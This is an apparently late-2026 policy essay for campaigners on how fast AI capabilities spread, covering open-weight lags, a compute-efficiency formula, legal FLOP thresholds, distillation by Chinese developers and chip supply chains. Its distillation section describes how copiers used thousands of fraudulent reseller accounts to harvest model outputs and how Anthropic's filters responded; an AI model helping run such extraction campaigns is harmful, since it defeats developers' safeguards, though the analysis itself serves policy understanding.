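Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. It widens when a leading company develops a new kind of model, and narrows as the others work out how it did so. They divide the history of language models into three eras, and find that open-weight models matched the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. The second era began with OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering, and open-weight models matched it in 8.5 months. The third began with Claude Opus 4.5, which could work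 reliably as a software agent, and open-weight models matched it in 4.8 months.

This is thin evidence for a trend. There are only three eras, and the result depends on which models and tests represent them. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the third era's tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, so using GPT-5.2 instead would make the drop from eight and a half months much smaller. The figure for o1-preview is also debatable. Cloutier and colleagues count until May 2025, when DeepSeek updated its R1 model, but the forum study finds that the original R1 passed several of o1-preview's thresholds in January 2025, after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues add that Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

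The findings don't show a clear trend in the gap. The forum study found that it had been growing since January 2025, AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, and Epoch AI found that it had increased slightly for general capability.

In late 2026, several observers thought that closed models were increasing their lead. They cited figures that do look dramatic from the Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that Artificial Analysis publishes alongside its Progress Index.

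| Date (2026) | Version of the index | Best closed model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Old | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | New | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Early December | New, slightly revised | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap quadrupled in four days in October, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced or updated many of its tests, so that 60 percent of the index now came from tests with private questions or answers. It had also added harder tasks, including scientific research and repairs to real software. Kimi may have fallen because its developers had prepared for the old public tests, or because it is weaker at the new kinds of work. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once, so the overall score can't show which.

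The results on individual tests suggest that the gap depends a good deal on the type of work. Kimi had the highest score of any model, 67 percent, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of using a computer's command line that the company kept from the old index. But it trailed the leader by 34 percent to 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets research tasks in the same kind of environment, and by 45 to 72 on a private set of hard physics questions. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights on 27 October, and the best models that people could download scored 32 overall. The gap that day was therefore 12 points if Kimi is counted and 26 if it is not.

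The increase from 12 points to 18 is better evidence, because the tests stayed almost the same, but it depends on when companies release models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in those weeks, and Kimi remained the best Chinese one. The same thing had happened earlier in the autumn. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘, 2026) describes how American companies released one flagship after another while Chinese companies offered only smaller, cheaper models. By October the open-weight gap on the old index had reached 12 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro alone cut it to 3.

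祁 accepts that the new tests explain much of Kimi's fall in the rankings but considers them an improvement because they are closer to the complex work that people now want from AI. That is reasonable, and it implies that the old estimate of a 3-point gap was too low. It doesn't imply that the gap itself grew in October.

The gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same, if the frontier is rising faster. This probably happened in 2026. Epoch AI's index put GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, at 158. By early November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. The comparison is rough because scores shift a little as new results come in, but the frontier seems to have gained twice as many points in less time. A four-month lag now means a larger gap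 in capability than it did before. On the evidence so far, closed models had a bigger capability lead by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether they were also further ahead in time.

### How to quote a lag

A campaign leaflet that cites a lag should name the capability, the test and the date. If it says only that "China is four months behind", an opponent can find a respectable source for two months or for ten. It could instead say, "In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model was as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier." That sentence will still be true after the next release, and it covers only hacking, since the institute did not test biology or persuasion.

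The demand should determine which lag to use. For a rule on publishing weights, the lag should end on the day the weights became public. For an agreement with China, it should end when a Chinese company first had the capability, and the launch date is the closest date outsiders can see. If a demand is worthwhile only when the lag is long, the campaign should check that it still makes sense at the short end of the range. Four months might be enough for software companies to fix known flaws, but it is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

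Campaigners should also recheck the figure shortly before they use it. Within one week in October 2026, a new model cut the gap on a widely quoted index from 12 points to 3, and new tests then brought it back to 12.

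## Working out when a capability becomes affordable to others

The lags in the previous section come from comparing models that already exist. A campaign also has to estimate how long it will be before a smaller company or a criminal group can afford a capability that only the largest developers can afford now. A rough estimate requires three numbers: the compute the capability needed at first, the compute the other group can pay for, and how fast the compute requirement falls. The third number is by far the least certain.

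### Why the same capability comes to need less compute

Training gets cheaper as chips do more computation per dollar and better methods need less computation. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories with 93 percent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

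Researchers have published better ways to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Another method, called mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of the model's weights. If each token uses a tenth of the weights, training takes roughly a tenth of the compute that a model of the same size would otherwise need, though the result is usually less capable than a same-sized model that uses all its weights. Better training text also helps. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style material and matched competing models with about twice as many weights.

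Once a developer publishes a method like these, every other developer with competent staff can use it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of this. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a more capable model, which benefits the largest developers too.

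Suppose methods improve sixfold a year, and three developers have steady compute budgets of 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP. The largest has just used its whole budget to train a model with a new capability. The middle developer can train an equally capable model after about 2.6 years, and the smallest after about 5.1 years. By the time the middle developer can do so, the largest can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would have taken 10²⁸ at the start. It still has a hundred times as much compute as the middle developer, so it will probably reach the next capability first too.

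In practice the leaders usually do even better than this, because they increase their budgets faster than others and keep some of their methods private. Their advantage shrinks only where there is little left to gain, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s.

Misuse can have a ceiling of this kind too, since many criminals need only a model that is good enough. Pilz and colleagues hope the leading developers will use their better models to find and repair security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

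### The formula

Let C be the compute that a capability needed when it first appeared, B the compute that another group can afford, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. After t years the capability needs C divided by g multiplied by itself t times, or C/gᵗ. The group can afford it when that figure has fallen to B. Solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study by Ho and colleagues behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, estimates g at about 6. If a capability needed 10²⁶ FLOP and a group can afford 10²⁴, then C/B is 100 and t is ln(100) / ln(6), or about 2.6 years.

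That assumes the group's compute budget never grows. If its compute doubles every year, the gap closes by a factor of 6 × 2 = 12 a year, and the wait falls to about 1.9 years. Even a group that spends the same amount of money each year gets more compute as chips improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, which would cut the wait to just over two years.

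The formula also helps to interpret the lags researchers have observed. If followers caught up only through better methods, a four-month lag would mean they had a little more than half the leader's compute. Many followers probably have less, and make up the difference partly through distillation. The formula therefore gives the wait for a group that trains its own model without copying anyone else's, and a group that can copy will usually get there sooner.

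### How fast methods improve

The sixfold figure is much less solid than the formula makes it look. Ho and colleagues reached it in three steps.

1. They took families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and measured how much capability rose with compute alone.
2. They looked at the best models over time and subtracted the part of the improvement that extra compute explained. They attributed the rest, 0.297 points a year on their scale, to better methods.
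3. They converted those points back into compute. One unit of the natural logarithm of compute was worth 0.168 points, so a year of better methods was worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute.

Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for the first step. They gave yearly gains by factors of 5, 4 and 20, with a statistical uncertainty range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The 20 comes from Llama 3.1, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats it as suspect because the researchers could not explain why this family differed so much from the others. Without it, the central estimate would be between 4 and 5. When the researchers tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a ninefold gain.

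Older estimates are lower. Kembery cites one for language models in which efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, about a 2.7-fold gain per year. For image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold improvement between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold per year.

| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years if the budget also doubles yearly | Months from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
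|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | Older estimate for language models | 4.6 | 2.7 | 28 |
| 4 | Llama 2 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 6 | Central estimate | 2.6 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 9 | Most efficient models | 2.1 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of g, raising the gain from 2.7 to 20 shortens the wait by a factor of only about three. A campaign can reasonably say that a hundredfold advantage in compute lasts between one and a half and five years, but it shouldn't quote the 2.6-year figure without that range.

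### Whether small developers gain as much

The formula uses a single g for everyone, which assumes that a method that cuts a giant developer's compute by five-sixths would cut a university group's by the same share. Ho and colleagues made this assumption because they lacked the data to test it, and they acknowledged that gains might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

More recent work suggests that the assumption is wrong for some of the most important methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a "retro" version without the improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. The improvements that work equally well at any size had little combined effect in small models. The researchers therefore trained the designs with different amounts of compute, and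 found that the gap between the modern Transformer and the LSTM widened as the models grew. They also treat the benefit of better balancing model size against the amount of training text as dependent on scale.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's efficiency gain can depend on the size of the training run. Mixture of experts might improve efficiency by only 1.1 times in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 4 times in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

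If this pattern is general, small groups have to wait longer than the formula predicts. Suppose the yearly gain is sixfold above 10²⁵ FLOP but only threefold below it. The compute needed for a capability would still take about 15 months to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but another 25 months to fall to 10²⁴, for a total of about 3.4 years instead of 2.6. The correction matters most for individuals and small laboratories, and much less for a wealthy company only a factor of three or ten behind, since it works at nearly the same scale as the leaders.

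### Keeping methods secret

The formula also assumes that the other group knows the methods, which leading developers have become much less willing to share. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

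This secrecy probably lengthens the lag somewhat, but Pilz and colleagues point out that methods still spread through leaks, employees who change companies, and researchers elsewhere who have the same idea. A law could require a handful of companies to guard unpublished methods better. That would delay the spread a little, though the companies already have a strong commercial reason to guard them.

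A demand to suppress methods that are already public, or to stop researchers everywhere from publishing new ones, is unenforceable for the same reasons that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb failed. Such a ban would also have to cover an enormous amount of ordinary computer science, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train also makes a harmless one cheaper.

Rules on the compute that developers use to discover methods have better prospects. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If every developer halved its research compute and kept the same staff, progress would slow by about 27 percent, and the 2.6-year wait would grow to 3.5 years. The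 exponents are debatable, and a cut in one country would slow only that country's share of the research, but inspectors can at least count chips.

### Running a model at home

The cost of a capability includes running the model as well as training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, because of competition and better chips as well as better methods.

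In August 2025 Epoch AI studied which models people could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It calculated that the card's memory could hold a model of about 40 billion weights if each weight was compressed to about half a byte. It then compared the best open-weight models of that size with the best models of any kind. The small models trailed by 6 to 7 months on two broad measures of knowledge and reasoning and on a test of hard science questions, and by about 12 months in a ranking based on users' preferences.

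Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Models that reason at length also need extra memory to do so, which leaves less for their weights. Even so, a capability that existed only in the largest data centres could run on a home computer about a year later.

The owner of the card could not have used it to train the model. If the card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 300 years. Somebody with far more compute had to train the model and publish the weights. An individual's access therefore depends less on the formula than on whether a well-funded developer anywhere decides to publish a model's weights.

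### Legal thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets it at 10²⁶. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training and only a few companies can afford the largest runs. But the thresholds are fixed, while the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

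With a sixfold yearly gain, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The table's other estimates put that time between 9 and 28 months. A model just large enough to be covered by California's law could by then have an equally capable successor too small even for the European one. Some dangerous models may never come near either threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, who worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

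In December 2026, the problem proved more advanced than many outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less, including some that advanced the frontier. The very largest models may have used more, but a regulator who relied only on California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

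Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, according to Sam McCandlish, one of its founders. He said the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs") also reports his view that regulators should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

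David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10²⁷, and that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October he had warned that a bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

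Sacks has a point about the long run, because a fixed threshold covers more companies over time while the models just below it become more capable. A company that can afford 10²⁴ FLOP today and doubles its compute every year will cross 10²⁵ in a little over three years, perhaps with a model that is unremarkable by then. But Kaplan's disclosure weakens the claim that 10²⁵ is far from the frontier, since 10²⁷ may be typical of the largest models while some dangerous ones use less.

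How to revise a compute threshold depends on what the law is for. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three to keep covering that capability. Each cut would bring in more developers, until the regulator was supervising ordinary start-ups and university groups. If the law is meant to cover only the leading developers, the threshold should follow the largest training runs, which usually means raising it. The law would then stop covering older capabilities as they spread. A campaign that asks for "a compute threshold" without choosing between these aims may get one that achieves neither.

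Kembery notes that supporters of thresholds expect governments to adjust them, but that nobody has settled what evidence or procedure governments should use. The European law partly addresses this, because its scientific panel can prompt action on a model below the threshold. A campaign could ask for that power and a compulsory yearly review, and for developers to report their training compute confidentially so that the reviewers have data to use.

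Another possibility is to measure the result of training instead of the compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would not go out of date as a limit on compute does. But Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could make a model considerably more dangerous in that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

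A compute threshold can therefore only delay the spread of a capability, and only if someone keeps revising it. Lower compute requirements can also weaken agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and inspectors have many more of them to find.

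## Limiting distillation from stronger models

The formula in the previous section gives the wait for a developer that doesn't copy other models. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, can shorten that wait considerably. It also gives campaigners a possible target, because a developer distilling the best closed models has to get the answers from the handful of American companies that own them.

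### How it works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other one the student.

1. The developer picks a student, either its own model or an open-weight one, and prepares many questions in the area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers. Ideally it also gets the teacher's reasoning, because the working shows the student how to reach an answer.
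3. It throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as with any other text.
4. It continues with its own reinforcement learning. The student attempts new problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small early project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights on the resulting 10,750 examples.

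Developers also distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. In the original form of the technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, which contains less information but is still very useful.

### How much it saves

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into several smaller ones, using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of hard science questions.

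| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the largest student on the examples once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five thousand times as much. But this comparison leaves out most of the compute used to train the students, because they were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already been through ordinary training.

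The table also shows how much the benefit depends on the test. The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but only about a third on AIME. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, it did little better than guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities.

Evidence on broad abilities is patchier. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests despite training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. On other tests, the smaller model does considerably worse.

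In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. By the previous section's formula, if methods improve sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 15 months behind. If distillation makes its compute three to five times as effective, the lag falls to between five and eight months, close to many of the lags that researchers have measured. On these assumptions, stopping distillation completely would delay such a developer by another seven to ten months.

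### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the companies had bought access through resellers.

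In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. But he wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and would allow but not require sanctions.

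China's Commerce Ministry answered in July, after reports that American officials were considering sanctions. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry complained of "AI hegemony" and a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also threatened to respond if the United States substantially harmed China's interests. Chinese regulators were milder when they met American officials in Chengdu that month. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

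The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest official accusation of distillation in a joint advisory in September. The three American agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In its documents, the government encouraged the technique but did not tell companies to copy American models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competing models.

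### How much Chinese progress depends on it

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, collects much of the evidence for Washington's view. By June 2026 Anthropic had attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges to four Chinese companies, including 28.8 million by Alibaba over about six weeks. SCSP concedes that nobody has independently verified these numbers. It also recognises real Chinese engineering gains, and warns that test scores can't separate those gains from the effects of copying.

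SCSP's own chart doesn't fit well with the idea that distillation explains most of the narrowing of the gap. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The security agencies date the earliest campaign they describe to late 2024 and several others to 2025, so the lead was growing again as the known campaigns multiplied. It might have grown faster without them, but the chart can't show that.

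The case that people oversell distillation rests mainly on the fourth step. Training on distilled answers gives a student model a good start, but the biggest gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that reinforcement learning can work without starting from worked examples, although it was less efficient and the model had some odd habits. Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper and quicker, but if they lost access to American models, they could also pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American companies already do with their own experts.

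This is a convincing argument that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, but a less convincing one that the loss wouldn't matter, because switching to a slower and more expensive method would delay that progress. Epoch AI agrees that copiers still need to do their own reinforcement learning, but thinks distillation gives them a severalfold benefit.

The agencies' case has a different weakness. They infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is central, but a company might collect many cheap answers even if each one helped only a little. Their details also need checking. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, in which case the dates are wrong.

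Researchers could get better evidence by training only one of two copies of a model on a stronger model's answers, putting both through the same reinforcement learning, and comparing them on private tests. If the copy that never saw those answers nearly caught up, at little extra cost, the sceptics would be right. Just Security notes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company, and that the assessments in the Model Theft Act could provide that information.

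A natural experiment may also have begun in October 2026, when Anthropic announced stronger defences. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, the lag should grow in models whose developers collected their data after that date, especially in programming and other work that copiers targeted. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale only eleven days after the announcement, so it is weak evidence either way. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret if copiers had switched to another American company's models.

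### Rules for the companies that sell access

A demand that Chinese companies stop distilling American models is unenforceable at present. American courts have little power over these companies, and outsiders can't inspect their training data. AI-written text is also common online, so a model can pick up another model's writing patterns by accident. Researchers have tried to identify which models another model was trained on from the words it overuses, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this proves.

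Rules for the companies that sell access do better on the five questions. Few companies have frontier models to guard, and they are subject to American law. They can count every token they sell and detect some breaches as they happen. Nobody can recall an answer once a copier has saved it, but a single answer is worth very little, so stopping a distillation campaign halfway still helps. A late response is therefore much more useful against distillation than against the theft of a model's weights.

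Usage limits on each account are the simplest rule and probably the weakest. Anthropic traced Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges to almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks, an average of around 26 a day per account. An ordinary programmer could easily make more requests than that. A limit low enough to stop the copying would make the product useless to many honest customers.

Identity checks on heavy users have the same problem if they apply to accounts one at a time. Anthropic found one reseller that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The checks have to cover resellers and groups of accounts that appear to act together. Copiers will still get some accounts through, but each account will cost them more.

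Sharing information among AI companies is the easiest of these measures. Copiers spread their requests over several companies and cloud services, so each company sees only some of them. Semafor reported in April that American AI companies had begun sharing information. According to Just Security, however, companies have held back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information. A campaign could ask them for a similar statement on distillation, which would not require a vote in Congress or China's agreement.

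Sanctions would penalise copying after it happens. The government could bar American firms from supplying a company by putting it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or could freeze its American assets. Just Security favours keeping sanctions optional, so that the president can offer to withhold them if the copying stops. As of mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Z.ai is already on the list, yet its models are among the best that anyone can download. Sanctions also do little about secondary copying. Once one Chinese company publishes a distilled model's weights, others can learn from that model without contacting an American server.

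Delaying or restricting a release limits distillation more directly, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A three-month delay would therefore delay copying of that model by about three months. But it would also keep the model from everyone else, and rivals could still copy older models or improve their own in the meantime. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public did not preserve its lead in building cyberattacks for long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

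### What Anthropic's defences achieved

A company can also make its model's answers less useful to copiers. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the first scored 80.4 percent and the second 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning lowers the student's score, but we can't tell how much of the benefit remains without knowing the student's score before distillation.

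Anthropic now restricts access to this reasoning, uses automated filters to detect attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that copiers now harvest 90 to 99 percent less data.

That is a large reduction, but copiers may not need much data. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Cutting that by 90 to 99 percent would leave 1 to 10 billion, and DeepSeek's student models needed about 4 billion. The comparison is rough, since those models were small and did well mainly on narrow tests. Still, cutting the data copiers collect doesn't reduce the ability they copy by the same proportion.

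Anthropic has also warned that copiers can move to less well protected models. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, who are paying customers, and that doing nothing is easier for a company. This is a good reason for a law that applies the same minimum standard to every company selling access to a frontier model. According to Zhou, however, David Sacks has suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent. That might be true if every leading company had such defences.

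On the estimates above, such a law would delay the spread of AI capabilities by less than a year if perfectly enforced, and by perhaps a few months in practice. Enforcement would also have to keep up with each new model and each new way around the defences.

### Who else pays

Anthropic says its filters' false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to a thousand blocked requests per million legitimate ones. It charges for blocked requests, even those blocked by mistake. Some customers have had to rewrite software that relied on the old access. Anthropic has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because people trying to copy its models often posed as them. These groups tend to have the least time and money for paperwork.

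The security agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A scientist who tests a model with thousands of similar questions can look like a copier, and might unknowingly publish results based on altered answers. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to study how the model reaches its decisions. A campaign could ask for a registration scheme that gives researchers unaltered answers, and for a quick appeal when a company blocks someone by mistake.

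Measures against Chinese companies also affect American ones, because companies in the two countries copy and borrow from each other. In July, Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. The House committee examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, and found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The Chinese ministry says nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access.

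A Senate defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using a range of Chinese models and models that others derive from them, including by distillation. An American company that trained its model on a Chinese model's answers could lose military customers. Full sanctions would go further and might disrupt hosting and licensing arrangements for products already on sale. Just Security, which supports sanctions, recommends exemptions and time to wind down existing contracts. A campaign for sanctions should ask for both from the start, because otherwise American start-ups may oppose it and win more sympathy than its other opponents.

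## Controlling AI chips and data centres

A developer that loses access to a stronger model's answers can still train its own model if it has enough chips. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. China has ended up with far fewer chips than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind, so people who think the controls work and people who think they have failed can both cite evidence.

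### Who makes the chips

An AI chip has two main parts. Logic dies, which are pieces of silicon covered in tiny circuits, do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them and supply the model's weights and data. Factories print the circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto the silicon. A data centre's owner then connects thousands of finished chips so they can train one model together.

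| Step | Main firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the densest circuits | ASML only | None in production |
| Making advanced logic dies | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and XMC, just starting |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD, Amazon and others | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and others |
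| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others |

The number of firms grows along the supply chain. ASML has no competitor, while the five American data-centre companies together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Controls near the start of the chain are the easiest to enforce. They are also the slowest to take effect, because withholding a lithography machine reduces the supply of chips only years later. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

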